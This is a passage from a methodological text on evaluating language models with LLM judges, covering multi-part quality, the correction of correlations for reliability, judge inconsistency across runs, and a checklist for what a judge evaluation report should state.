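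The other view is that quality has several parts, so a model can be better in one way and worse in another. Feuer and colleagues write that capabilities are "vector-valued, not scalar-valued", meaning that describing them takes a list of numbers. Averaging a knowledge test with a safety test is then a choice about how much each one matters, not a way to remove error. They propose calling one model better aligned than another only if it wins on knowledge, instructions and safety together. They concede that even this definition makes the controversial assumption that there is a single "better aligned" model.

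Guerdan and colleagues allow for both, since their formula keeps slips of attention separate from real differences of opinion. A tester can make a similar separation for two measures with a standard correction for noise. If the measures have reliabilities $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and a correlation of $r_{12}$, the correlation between the underlying qualities is

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}.$$

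Suppose both reliabilities are 0.6. A correlation of 0.58 then corrects to 0.97, about what we would expect if the two measures were noisy measurements of the same quality. A correlation of 0.30 corrects to only 0.50, so the two measures mostly track different things, and adding raters won't make them agree closely. Shared errors inflate $r_{12}$ and can make two qualities look like one. Feuer and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 and 0.51, but without the reliabilities we can't tell whether their judge's scores reflect one quality or more than one.

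How the tester should report the results depends on why the measures disagree. If the disagreement is error, the tester should publish one estimate, corrected for reliability, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the correction. If quality has several parts, the tester should publish a result for each part and, where readers need a single ranking, state the weights behind it. The weights don't affect which model ranks higher when one model wins on every part. For example, the Tulu version of Llama beats the Magpie version on knowledge, instructions and safety, so it wins under any weighting of those three. Magpie can win only if the judge's score also counts.

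Reporting the result for each measure separately is the safer default, because the separate results can't be recovered from a published average. Readers who think the measures all reflect a single quality can still combine the results later.

### What a report on a judge should state

The report should also include repeat runs, because a judge's scores can vary between them. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that this variation is sometimes so large that the scores are close to arbitrary. In Stureborg and colleagues' experiments on summaries, GPT-4's repeated ratings agreed with each other less (α = 0.587) than the ratings of different human experts did (α = 0.659).

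A report should state:

- the exact version of the judge, its prompt and rating scale, and how the tester counted ties and reversed verdicts
- what each quality measure records, and whether the labellers and the judge answered the same question
- whether the judge or a model from its family helped to produce the quality measure
- raw agreement and κ, with the judge's errors in each direction counted separately
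- the results under each measure on the same answers, with margins of error, before any averaging
- how often human raters agreed with each other, and how often the judge agreed with itself on a repeat run
- which features of an answer, such as length, sway the judge more or less than they sway people
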